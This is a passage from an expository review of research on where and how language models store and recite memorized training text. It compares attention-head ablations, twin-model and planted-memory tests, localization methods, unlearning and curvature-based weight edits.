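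They hypothesize that the model looks paragraphs up by their rare words. The head would gather these words into a signature, which the model would use to find the right paragraph in memory. The signature would usually be unique, because few documents contain the same combination of rare words.

Some of their evidence fits this idea. When they replaced the tokens of a prefix one at a time with random ones, a few distinctive tokens often had a large effect, even early in the prefix. Replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end, shortened one exact match by 45 tokens. Fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients also reduced recitation, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not.

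Other results fit less well. On average, replacing a single token did less harm to memorized continuations than to others, so any signature would have to work with a word missing. Activation patching pointed to components other than this head. The correlation also covers all the paragraphs, most of which the model cannot recite, so the head favors rare words in ordinary text too. It may simply pass on informative words, which help with many kinds of prediction.

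### Twin models with and without a passage

Huang and colleagues tested memorization more directly by inducing it. They took a saved copy of a Pythia model from partway through its training and continued the training twice, once on the original data and once with new 256-token sequences replacing some of that data at regular intervals. The sequences came from web pages newer than the Pile, so the saved copy had not seen them. This resembles Feldman's comparison, but with a single pair of models.

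In one experiment, researchers included a sequence in a single batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. They then trained the model for 200 steps and measured the longest stretch of the sequence it could reproduce. With batches of 128 examples, Pythia-6.9B reproduced about 12 tokens at its peak, or about 5 when the sequence's tokens were in random order. Pythia's normal training uses batches of 1,024, and larger batches weakened the model's memory of ordinary sequences. Models up to this size are therefore very unlikely to recite an arbitrary passage after training on it once.

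Better models memorized longer stretches of text. When a passage was inserted repeatedly into the training data, copies of a model saved later in training learned longer stretches of it than earlier copies did. A model with 2.8 billion weights also learned longer stretches from 20 repetitions than one with 160 million weights did from 40.

The shuffled sequences test the rare-word hypothesis. They contain the same rare words as the originals, so a signature would identify them just as well, yet the models memorized them less in all but one comparison. Huang and colleagues infer that recitation requires more than a unique identifier. But a model must also store the text that the signature identifies, and a random list of tokens takes much more information to store than a predictable sentence. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a lookup, though it is good evidence that a model's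 general ability to predict text makes memorizing easier.

### Which recited words depend on the prompt

Next, Huang and colleagues traced individual recited tokens back to the prompt. They replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with activity from unrelated text, then checked whether a later recited token changed. No single position in the prompt controlled the whole passage, and tokens further into the passage depended less on the prompt. Some followed from nearby words instead, such as a closing parenthesis after an opening one. When a token did depend on the prompt, replacing the activity at a middle layer could change it, so the model was using processed information and not just the identity of a prompt word.

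Huang and colleagues suggest that a model memorizes only some of the tokens and predicts the rest as it would in any other text. In the newsletter notice, the model would have to remember "TIME", but any model could add "Policy" after "Terms of Use and Privacy".

The patching results alone do not establish this. Either of two prompt tokens may be enough to trigger a memory, the either-or case that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. A recited word can also trigger the next one. Once the model has written "TIME. You can unsubscribe", those words may identify the notice just as well as the prompt did, and the patching left them in place. A token can therefore come from memory without depending on the prompt.

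The twin model, which had never trained on the passages, provides clearer evidence. It correctly predicted about 25% of 2,000 recited tokens in 120 passages. The share is probably higher for ordinary text, because some of the passages were shuffled, which makes their tokens hard to predict without memorizing them. Eichin and colleagues found similar evidence in Pythia-1B. Early in training, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in sequences it would later recite, and about 40% in similar sequences that it never learned to recite.

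### Swapping parts between the twins

For the other three quarters of the tokens, Huang and colleagues copied activity from the memorizing model into its twin. Activity from the last layer made the twin produce the next recited token 85% of the time, so each model can largely use the other's activity. In general, though, activity from one layer could make the twin produce one or two recited tokens but almost never four.

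They also asked whether each block needs weights that have trained on the passage. For an MLP block, they calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none).

p_out is how often the twin produces the recited token when it receives the block's output from the memorizing model. p_in is how often it does so when it receives only the block's input and processes it with its own weights, and p_none is how often it does so when it receives neither. If the three rates were 50%, 34% and 10%, R would be (34 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.6, meaning that 60% of the block's effect does not require weights trained on the passage.

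R was above 0.5 for most MLP and attention blocks in the 160-million-weight model. It was only about 0.3 for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4, so these blocks probably store some of the information specific to the passages. Models could also memorize passages with their attention heads frozen, so memorizing a passage does not require a new head.

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization is intertwined with general language ability, much as Du and colleagues concluded for wrong sums. The high values of R are somewhat weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the twins started from the same weights and trained on nearly the same data, so most of their blocks would behave alike whatever the mechanism. Anything the memorizing model has stored about a passage must be in the weights that differ. The low values suggest that more of it is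 in the lower layers, which agrees with Stoehr and colleagues' gradients, and the failure to transfer four tokens is evidence against a single block that contains a whole passage.

### Disabling attention in the last layers

A different kind of experiment seemed to place memorization in the top layers of the network. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) took six models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights and disabled attention in one layer at a time by making every position attend only to itself. They left the MLP blocks in place.

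Bypassing attention in the last quarter of the layers often reduced recitation considerably, while scores on general tests hardly fell. Bypassing it in the early layers ended recitation too, but the models could no longer write coherent text. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization. The effect was weaker in larger models.

One of their further experiments undermines this conclusion. When they disabled attention throughout *any* quarter of the layers, exact recitation fell almost to zero, so it needs all four quarters. The last quarter stands out because the general tests depend on it least. Three of the five tests are multiple-choice, and a model can still choose the right answer after small changes in its predictions that would break a 32-token match.

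Menta and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Disabling attention in one layer changes the activity at the last position by at most

(1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α) + an approximation error.

‖W‖ is the most the MLP can enlarge a signal, M is the largest difference between the last position's activity and that of any other position, and α is the attention that the last position already gives itself. Later layers can enlarge the change further, which helps explain why early cuts do so much damage. But this is true of everything the model writes, recited or not, so it does not show where the memory is stored. An upper limit also does not show how large the change actually is.

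### Guessing and recalling

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, try to reconcile the early-layer and late-layer findings by suggesting that they concern different kinds of text. They turned the attention patterns of three Pythia models into images, with one square grid per layer, and trained small image networks to sort passages into categories using these images. The networks should learn a set of categories easily if it reflects real differences in how attention works.

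They first tried an existing scheme with four classes: text the model has not memorized, text that occurs often in the training data, text that follows a pattern, and all other memorized text. The networks' lowest F1 score for any class was 64.7%. This score combines the share of a class that a classifier finds with the share of its choices that are correct. A simpler scheme reached 89.0%:

- Guess: memorized text with enough overlap between prefix and continuation to predict about half the continuation or more.
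- Recall: all other memorized text.
- Non-memorized: text the model does not recite.

Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but the gap in results remains after adjusting for chance. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfection scores 100, the result is 84 with three classes and 53 with four. Repetition in the training data clearly makes memorization more likely, but how often a passage occurs there made little difference to the attention patterns.

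For Guess passages, the networks relied heavily on the lower layers, especially layer 6 of Pythia-12B, where attention links repeated phrases. For Recall passages, they relied most on the last layers, where each token attends to the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues report that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples are code, and they think code's strict syntax explains why the lower layers were important in those samples. Menta and colleagues' cuts would instead have disrupted how the last layers process Recall passages.

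The distinction between guessing and recalling is useful, but it does not resolve the disagreement about layers. The Guess class largely consists of passages with repeated phrases, so attention between those phrases almost certainly distinguishes it. As with a probe, the features that help a classifier tell passages apart do not necessarily produce the text. Dentan and colleagues left out the MLP blocks and did not disable layers separately for each kind of passage.

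There is also evidence against their explanation. Eichin and colleagues excluded most code and text with repeated phrases, and still found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorization. Huang and colleagues' swaps, which used ordinary web text and shuffled versions of it, also pointed to lower layers. More likely, the lower layers contribute more of what is specific to a passage and the upper layers turn it into exact words. Cutting either would then end the recitation, as Menta and colleagues observed. Dankers and Titov found partly similar results for mislabeled sentences.

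### Circuits for starting and continuing

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for much smaller parts of GPT-Neo 125M that control recitation. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recites and shortened each prompt until the model stopped reciting. At that point, one token makes the difference between the model reciting the passage and writing its own text. They then compared the model's activity on paired inputs to find the connections involved in starting a recitation and in continuing one.

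The circuit that starts a recitation had 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, and the circuit that continues one had 14. When Lasy and colleagues disrupted the starting circuit during a recitation, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to 12%. The continuing circuit had only a limited effect on starting. They suggest that a compact trigger gives access to a memory spread more widely through the model.

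These circuits may not be specific to memory. They worked poorly when the researchers replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of activity from the paired input. They stopped recitation in code and web pages as well as in Wikipedia, but were much less able to induce it. The pairs for the continuing circuit differ only in their last token, such as a period or "who" after "is a Polish weightlifter". Replacing the period's signal with the signal for "who" should disrupt any continuation, memorized or not. The 14 connections may therefore do little more than carry the latest token forward. Many of the examples are also short biographies with a common format, so a model would predict many of their words without having memorized them.

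### One head in small models, many in larger ones

Eichin and colleagues followed memorization through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they chose 32 recited sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, 32 that occur at most five times, and matching sequences that the model does not recite. They then simulated training steps. An update u changes the error on a sequence by

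−‖Φ‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ, u),

where Φ is the average gradient of that error along the step. A positive cosine means that the update reduces the error.

In Pythia-1B, the cosine between a sequence and the update from that sequence was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent recited sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the others. Lower layers and MLP blocks contributed most to this cosine. Updates from other text tended to work against the frequent sequences but not the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues think the frequent sequences need repetition because other training keeps weakening them.

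They also tested attention heads one by one in the three most relevant attention layers. In Pythia-1B, removing head 0 in layer 0 left only 6 of the 64 recited sequences intact. It also raised the average error on the other sequences by about 0.25, which typically makes a correct token about 22% less probable, so the head also contributes to ordinary prediction. Given the role of the MLP blocks, this head may pass on words from the prompt that those blocks need. They found no such head when they ran the same search in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

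Larger comparisons also make a universal memory head unlikely. Chen and colleagues ablated heads and found a small set that mattered for reciting most kinds of text. These heads were in similar layers within a model family but in different layers between families. A head that matters for reciting every kind of text may also be one the model needs to write text it hasn't memorized.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed many attention heads at once. They trained an on-off switch for every head to find those that a model can lose without getting worse at predicting a chosen set of texts. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text and reduced the number of passages it recited from 5,540 to 473. Removing a different set of heads, selected with another test, reduced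 the number to 1,133.

Removing 729 random heads reduced recitation even further, to 330 passages, but badly damaged general prediction. The selected heads may therefore have no special connection with memory. The model can predict Wikipedia text without them, and removing almost any large group of heads reduces recitation.

This fragility differs from that of mislabeled images, whose wrong labels tend to have small margins. In the undamaged GPT-2-XL, the top token led the runner-up by an average of 7.68 points in recited passages, compared with 2.02 in other text. Removing the selected heads reduced these leads to 3.86 and 1.76. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found that heads more often put nearly all their attention on one position in recited text, and that this difference shrank along with the lead, a link they describe as a correlation. The wide lead suggests that many heads support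 each recited token. A long passage can still fail because every token must keep its lead, including the one with the smallest.

### How much each kind of text needs

Language models need the fewest dedicated mechanisms to recite code, templates and number sequences. A model can produce these by copying from the prompt or continuing a pattern, as it would with new text, so removing the attention heads that do this would also harm ordinary prediction. If the model would produce the same passage without having trained on it, the recitation is not a memorized exception.

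A model needs passage-specific information to recite prose that occurs many times in its training data, because a model that wasn't trained on the passage picks different words. The best evidence places more of this information in the lower layers, spread over attention and MLP blocks that also process other text. The model's general ability to predict text then supplies many of the remaining words. Of the three possible arrangements, this is closest to the one in which the rule and its exceptions share a computation. Small models can depend heavily on one attention head in an early layer, but that head isn't used only for recitation.

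The evidence that models recite prose word for word is weaker when the prose occurs only a few times in the training data. In many apparent cases, the model could have guessed the passage, or the data contains near-copies that were not counted. Eichin and colleagues removed text with repeated phrases, but some of their 32 rare sequences per model could still follow templates, which would make them easier to guess.

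Shuffled text is the closest equivalent of 3 + 4 = 9, because a model's general machinery can predict hardly any of it. If models have parts that serve only memorized passages, those parts should be easiest to find with shuffled text. Huang and colleagues analyzed shuffled and ordinary sequences together when they swapped parts between the twins. Calculating R separately for the shuffled sequences would show whether a model still relies on its general machinery even when it helps so little with prediction.

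## Planted memories as a test of localization methods

A method that identifies the neurons behind a memory is hard to check, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores the memory. Comparing two methods' lists of neurons shows only whether the methods agree. Ablating the neurons shows whether recitation depends on them, but they may only relay a signal rather than store the memory. One solution is to plant a memory in a known place and test which methods find it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* with a test called INJ, for injection. They paired it with DEL, for deletion, which uses passages that models memorized in ordinary training.

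### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

Both tests look only at neurons in the MLP blocks. Such a block computes

h = σ(Wx) and o = Σᵢ hᵢvᵢ,

where x is its input, hᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream when it is active.

For INJ, Chang and colleagues picked 0.1% or 1% of these neurons at random across all layers. They then trained the output vectors of those neurons on one new sentence, with every other weight frozen. The 156 sentences define things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models' training data are older than that. They used a separate copy of the model for each sentence and trained it until it typically gave each correct token a probability of about 95%.

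A localization method then selects a fixed share of the neurons in each layer, and its score is the share of the trained neurons that it found. If the researchers trained 100 neurons and a method selects 100, including 48 of the trained ones, its score is 48%. The other 52 neurons it selected were not trained on the sentence.

### Five ways to rank neurons

Chang and colleagues tested five methods:

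- **Zero-Out** switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the error on the passage rises.
- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activity by the length of its output vector, which measures how much the neuron writes during the passage.
- **Integrated Gradients** raises a layer's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and adds up each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct tokens.
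- **Slimming** gives every neuron a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trains the multipliers to preserve the passage while pushing as many as possible toward 0. The neurons that keep high multipliers matter most.
- **Hard Concrete** works like Slimming but pushes each multiplier close to either 0 or 1, which better matches switching a neuron fully on or off.

The localization methods' running times for one passage in Pythia-6.9B ranged from 0.3 seconds for Activations to eight and a half hours for Zero-Out. Slimming took 12 seconds, Hard Concrete a minute and Integrated Gradients 43 minutes.

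### Deleting passages the model already knows

For DEL, Chang and colleagues collected 505 memorized passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2-XL, including poems, addresses and software licenses. For each passage, they switched off the 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons that a method ranked highest in every layer except the lowest. They then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly given the true preceding text, which is a less brittle measure than an exact match. They also measured this on all the other memorized passages, which a precise method should not affect.

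The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B. In INJ, the researchers trained 0.1% of the neurons, and each method selected 0.1% of them. In DEL, they switched off 0.5% of the neurons. The DEL losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | INJ: trained neurons found | DEL: loss on the target passage | DEL: loss on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
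| Slimming | 48.3% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activations | 21.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.0% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 16.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method does far better than chance, and Hard Concrete and Slimming lead in both tests. The two tests rank the five methods in only roughly the same order, although Chang and colleagues report that the order is the same. Activations beats Integrated Gradients at finding planted neurons in both Pythia models at this setting, but does less damage to the target passage in DEL. The agreement between the tests is therefore better evidence for the top two methods than for the full ranking.

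Chang and colleagues think the leading methods do well because they choose many neurons together, while the others score each neuron separately. The results for Zero-Out fit this explanation. It measures the exact effect of removing one neuron, but two neurons that can substitute for each other will both look unimportant. Success on a small model also doesn't reliably predict success on a larger one. In GPT-2 with 124 million weights, Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients each found about 54% of the planted neurons, nearly as many as the leading methods, but in GPT-2-XL they found about 14%.

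### Damage to other passages

No method could erase one passage without damaging others. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered the target passage's score by 57.7 points and the other memorized passages' scores by 14.7. With Integrated Gradients, both losses were smaller, at 32.3 and 4.9. With only 0.1% of neurons switched off, Hard Concrete's losses were 29.2 and 3.8, so the two methods are about equally precise in this model when they damage the target by similar amounts. In Pythia-2.8B, however, Integrated Gradients damages other passages less.

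The harm often fell on related passages. In GPT-2-XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address damaged recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. The methods also picked overlapping neurons for the order of the planets and the order of the zodiac signs. DEL can't show whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. In the second case, no method could separate them.

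In GPT-2-XL, removing about six neurons from each of 47 layers erased far more of a passage than removing the same total, about 300, from any single layer except the lowest. The 47 layers exclude the lowest because removing neurons there also badly damages other passages. This is some evidence that none of the 47 layers held the passage alone, since removing 300 neurons from a layer that did should have erased at least as much as removing six from each.

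### What the two tests can prove

INJ guarantees that the new information is in the trained neurons, but storing it may require only some of them. A method that leaves out the unneeded ones is then unfairly given a lower score. Chang and colleagues reduced this problem by training fewer neurons, which makes it more likely that all of them are needed. Scores rose when they trained 0.1% of the neurons instead of 1%.

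The larger problem is that INJ tests methods on memories it has already confined to a few neurons. It changes only the output weights of those neurons, whereas ordinary training changes every weight, including those that determine which inputs a neuron responds to and those in the attention heads. Dentan and colleagues argue that a recited paragraph, unlike a single fact, is not stored in one place and depends on many triggers in the prompt. A good INJ score therefore shows that a method can find a compact memory if there is one, but the same method would still return a list of neurons if the memory were spread through the whole network.

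DEL avoids this by using natural memories, but it measures how much a memory depends on a neuron, so a neuron that only relays a signal can score well too. The test also covers only one kind of ablation, setting activity to zero.

### Planting at the level of single weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made the planting more like ordinary training. They object that INJ trains the chosen neurons on the new sentence without general text to balance it. They continued training models with 1 and 7 billion weights on a mixture of general text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. General text could change every weight, but each group's details could change only that group's own 5% of the weights, which the researchers had picked at random from most of the network.

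They then applied unlearning methods, which alter a model so that it stops giving out chosen information, to the details of people from three of the groups. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight that held the information shows more sign of alteration than one that did not. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, even though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights in advance scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the model leaked fewer of the addresses when they had been removed by this method than by the best existing one. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, however, the two methods resisted such training equally well, so lasting removal doesn't always require precision.

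Localization methods may still be able to find memories despite the low scores. An unlearning method can block an answer without changing the weights that store it. The planted weights are also scattered so evenly that every neuron in the eligible layers contains about the same share of them, so choosing particular neurons or layers does not help locate them. Boglioni and colleagues found that two of the methods were no more precise within the parts those methods had selected. But no one has shown that natural memories are scattered in this way.

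### The Hubble models

Another approach is to plant memories without choosing where the network stores them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra documents inserted, including book passages, made-up biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each document to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (some smaller collections used fewer levels), and removed matching documents from the web text to keep the counts accurate. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Even in the smaller training set, the insertions make up only 0.08% of the text.

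Comparing a model trained with insertions to one trained without them shows whether a model recites a passage because it trained on it or because the passage is easy to guess. The model without insertions provides one baseline. Within the model with insertions, the documents assigned zero copies provide another. This method resembles Feldman's comparison, but it uses one pair of models for thousands of documents instead of many training runs for each document.

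The pairs also show how memory grows with repetition. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the error on it, but the model began to recite more of the passage verbatim only at 16 copies. DEL uses only passages that a model can nearly recite, so it misses these weaker memories. The models trained on 500 billion tokens generally remembered less from the same number of copies.

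In six further models, Wei and colleagues inserted the documents during only part of training. Documents inserted in the first quarter were no longer remembered by the end of training, while those inserted in the last quarter were remembered better than by a model trained on them throughout. Later training can therefore erase a memory, and perhaps also change how the network stores it. INJ tests a memory immediately after planting it, before other training can affect it.

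Wei and colleagues also tried three unlearning methods on half of the documents that had 256 copies each. All three damaged the model's memory of the other half as well. Both halves came from the same collection and had the same number of copies per document, so differences in repetition cannot explain the damage.

They suggest using the insertions to test whether knowledge is stored in particular weights, though they did not run such a test. The biographies would suit it well because each contains a long random identification code, which a model cannot predict from general knowledge of language, alongside details such as a birthplace. A localization method could search separately for the neurons used to recall the code and those used to recall the birthplace, at each level of repetition. The models sometimes memorized one detail of a biography and not another, so treating a whole document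 as one memory may be a mistake.

In Hubble, unlike in INJ, the location of the planted memories is unknown. Comparing the weights of a pair may not reveal it, because the two models were trained separately from the beginning and the same neuron may have different functions in each. Huang and colleagues' twins are easier to compare this way because they split from the same partly trained model.

### Following a memory through training

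Eichin and colleagues looked for the places where training writes a memory. Their method divides the change in error on a passage x during one training step into

ℓ(after) − ℓ(before) = Σ I(z) + I(momentum) + I(decay),

where I(z) is the effect of each training sequence z in the batch, I(momentum) is the effect carried over from earlier steps, and I(decay) is the effect of weight decay. Each effect is itself a sum over all the weights, so the researchers can also assign it to layers or single weights. A step might lower the error by 0.05 through layer 1 and raise it by 0.03 through layer 8, for example, which the overall change of 0.02 would hide.

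Eichin and colleagues applied this to saved copies of six Pythia models. The copies lack the optimizer's records, so they left out momentum and estimated how training would scale the change to each weight. They also simulated each training step, inserting the passages under study into a batch of other text. The results therefore show what one more exposure would do at that point in training, not which exposures created the memory. Wei and colleagues released the optimizer's records for the Hubble models, so repeating the analysis on those models could include momentum.

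By step 256, Pythia-1B's error on frequently repeated passages that it would later recite had separated from its error on comparison passages. The same happened for rare passages by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Much of the memorization happened while the model was still learning basic grammar, whereas the addition networks of Du and colleagues applied the rule well before they memorized the exceptions. By step 10,000, a simple classifier using the error and the parts of the decomposition correctly predicted whether the model would recite a passage in 116 of 128 cases, compared with 108 using the error alone.

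The models forgot frequently repeated passages mostly in the lowest layers, and weight decay contributed to this forgetting. The Hubble models also forgot documents that stopped appearing, which supports this part of the account. The effect was weaker in larger Pythia models, which may explain why larger models forget less.

Eichin and colleagues then set the weights with the highest scores to zero. At first, most of these were in the input embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and zeroing them damaged ordinary prediction as much as recitation. So the weights that a passage changes most during training are not necessarily the ones needed to recite it. When the researchers excluded the embeddings, zeroing about one weight in 50,000 stopped Pythia-1B from reciting any of the 64 passages and raised the error on text it does not recite by less than 0.1.

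This set is very small, but it doesn't show where any one passage is stored. The researchers chose the weights by adding up the scores for all 64 passages, so they found what the passages have in common. Updates from one frequently repeated passage also tended to help the model with others, mainly through attention in the lower layers, which again suggests shared mechanisms. Eichin and colleagues did not test whether removing the weights for one passage leaves the other 63 intact, which is what DEL would measure. Most of the weights they removed were in attention layers, which INJ and DEL do not cover.

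## Separating recitation from general ability in language models

If researchers can edit a language model so that it stops reciting passages but keeps its other abilities, recitation is to that extent separable from those abilities. An edit that damages both is weaker evidence that they are inseparable, because a more precise edit might have removed only the recitation. Even after a successful edit, the model may still store the passages in its weights.

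Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights behind recitation in general rather than behind particular passages. They sorted the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error responds to changes in its weights.

### Why memories look flat on average

Training moves the weights toward a low point of the error. From there, a small step of size s in some direction raises the error by about ½cs², where c is the curvature in that direction. Even a tiny step raises the error noticeably if c is large, but the weights can move with almost no effect on the error if c is near zero.

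The error on a single memorized passage curves sharply along some directions, because a slight change to the weights the passage depends on breaks the recitation. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which makes directions that serve memorized passages flatter than those that serve shared skills. Suppose one direction serves a skill that all of 10,000 examples use, with a curvature of 2 for each, so its average curvature is also 2. Another direction serves one memorized passage, with a curvature of 500 for that passage and 0 for everything else, so its average is 0.05. A step of 0.1 along the second direction raises the error on the passage by 2.5 but the average error by only 0.00025. The same step along the first direction raises the average error by 0.01.

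Averaging across examples dilutes the sharp directions of each one. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but "dilute" is more accurate because the kind of curvature they estimate is never negative.

### Cutting out the flat components

Calculating every curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, it needs only two averages over a sample of text:

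A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ,

where a is the activity that enters the matrix and g is the gradient of the error at its output. The main directions of A, written vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, are the input patterns that occur most strongly. The main directions of G, written uᵢ with strengths λᵢ, are the outputs that affect the predictions most. The matrix is then a sum of components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

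Each component reads one input pattern and writes one output, and its curvature is about λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps components in order of decreasing curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, then sets the rest to zero. If the strengths were 3 and 1 for the outputs and 4 and 1 for the inputs, the four curvatures would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. A 60% share would keep one component, and a 75% share would keep two. Frequency filtering in modular addition also discards some components of the weights, but it requires knowing what the rule looks like.

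Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They measured curvature on about 20 million tokens of training text and kept 60% of the curvature in the MLP blocks of three of the model's 32 layers. The edit doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but they used one to choose the layers.

The table compares the result with that of BalancedSubnet (BSN), an existing method that is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. All figures are percentages.

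| Task | Original model | Curvature edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized web passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Completing famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School math problems in words | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

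BSN was trained on web passages but not quotations, and it generalized to the quotations much less well than the curvature edit did. So a large and varied set of memorized texts seems to depend on flat components.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, lowering the probability it gave the correct next token by about 17% on average. Since almost any damage can break an exact recitation, some of the drop in recitation may come from this general loss. But small slips don't account for all the failures, since the edited model got at least three quarters of the text right for only 8.8% of the web passages and 23.8% of the quotations. General damage also would not explain why logic survived so much better than arithmetic.

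A simpler edit, which selects components to remove by their strength in the weight matrix and ignores the text, worked about as well in this model. It reduced recitation to 3.0% for web passages and 17.5% for quotations, with slightly less harm to ordinary prediction. In a model with 1 billion weights, the curvature edit reduced recitation of quotations further (to 27.7%, against 39.6% for the simpler edit). Recitation therefore depends heavily on minor components of the weights, which can be found by strength as well as by curvature.

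The researchers also trained an image transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. After they edited its first and last layers, it reproduced the wrong labels for only 3.5% of the mislabeled images, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of them, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited network classified the mislabeled images nearly as well as images it had never seen. As in modular addition, the rule's answer must have been available in the network for most of the mislabeled images, even when it gave the wrong label. Networks trained with stronger weight decay usually showed a sharper separation between flat and curved components.

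### The loss of arithmetic and facts

One of the math problems concerns three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but made an arithmetic error, giving the total as 220 instead of 260.

This is hard to fit into a simple split between rule and memory, because addition is a rule. The model may have memorized many small sums, in which case the edit did remove memories. Another explanation is that the model adds by combining many narrow heuristics, each covering only some sums, as Du and colleagues' experiments suggested language models do. Ordinary text would rarely require any one of these heuristics, so they would look flat even though together they carry out a rule. Merullo and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account from the company where they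 work, compares the model with people who rely on multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

One could test this by measuring curvature on text that contains many different sums. The heuristics would then apply to many examples, so the edit should preserve them, while a memorized sum would still apply to only one.

Results on factual recall are consistent with this. Accuracy on one of the rarest kinds of fact, the name of a company's chief executive, fell by 78%, while accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. The model has to memorize both, since no rule produces either. So curvature mostly separates what the sampled text uses often from what it uses rarely. Rules tend to be used often and recited passages rarely, but some rules are rare and some memorized content is common.

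Stopping recitation doesn't have to reduce arithmetic ability this much. BSN suppressed the web passages almost as well and kept most of the model's mathematical ability, but it left far more of the quotations intact.

### Exact curvature in a small network

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment with a network small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 most curved directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real pictures but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, both kinds of accuracy rose together as they kept more directions.

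A second network was trained on real pictures, 10% of them mislabeled, and here the result depended on which pictures were used to measure curvature. With only clean pictures, the most curved directions of the whole network were tied more to the rule than to the wrong labels. Adding mislabeled pictures to the sample broke down this separation, though it remained visible in some individual layers.

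Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributes to the curvature in each direction. The noise images contributed mostly to the flattest directions, as the averaging argument predicts. The mislabeled images had the same share of the curvature in flat and sharp directions, probably because a mislabeled frog still looks like a frog, so the network processes it with the features it uses for other frogs.

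They then removed the sharpest directions for one picture at a time. If that picture was mislabeled, the network assigned it the true label more often than the wrong one. But with nine directions removed, the network still gave 99.8% of mislabeled pictures in general their wrong labels. Thin margins alone cannot explain this, because the other mislabeled pictures should have thin margins too. A wrong label may therefore have its own directions in the weights, even if it has no neurons of its own.

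A linear model explains how such a cut can help and when it does harm. Each input has r informative features and d random ones, which act as a barcode for that input. The model learns from n examples with noisy labels and uses the barcodes to fit part of the noise. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the average squared error on new inputs by

σ² · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 random ones, the gain is 100/889, or about 11% of σ². But informative features that vary too little become mixed with the barcodes in a finite sample, and cutting the flat directions then removes them as well. Arithmetic in a language model could be a weak but useful feature of this kind.

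In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a model to forget chosen texts but let the weights change only along flat directions, which barely affect the loss on text the model should keep predicting well. On two standard tests of unlearning, the models stopped producing most of the target material and kept abilities close to those of models retrained without it. So forgetting need not disturb the widely used directions. However, such a change could still block a memory without erasing it.

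### Memorization sinks

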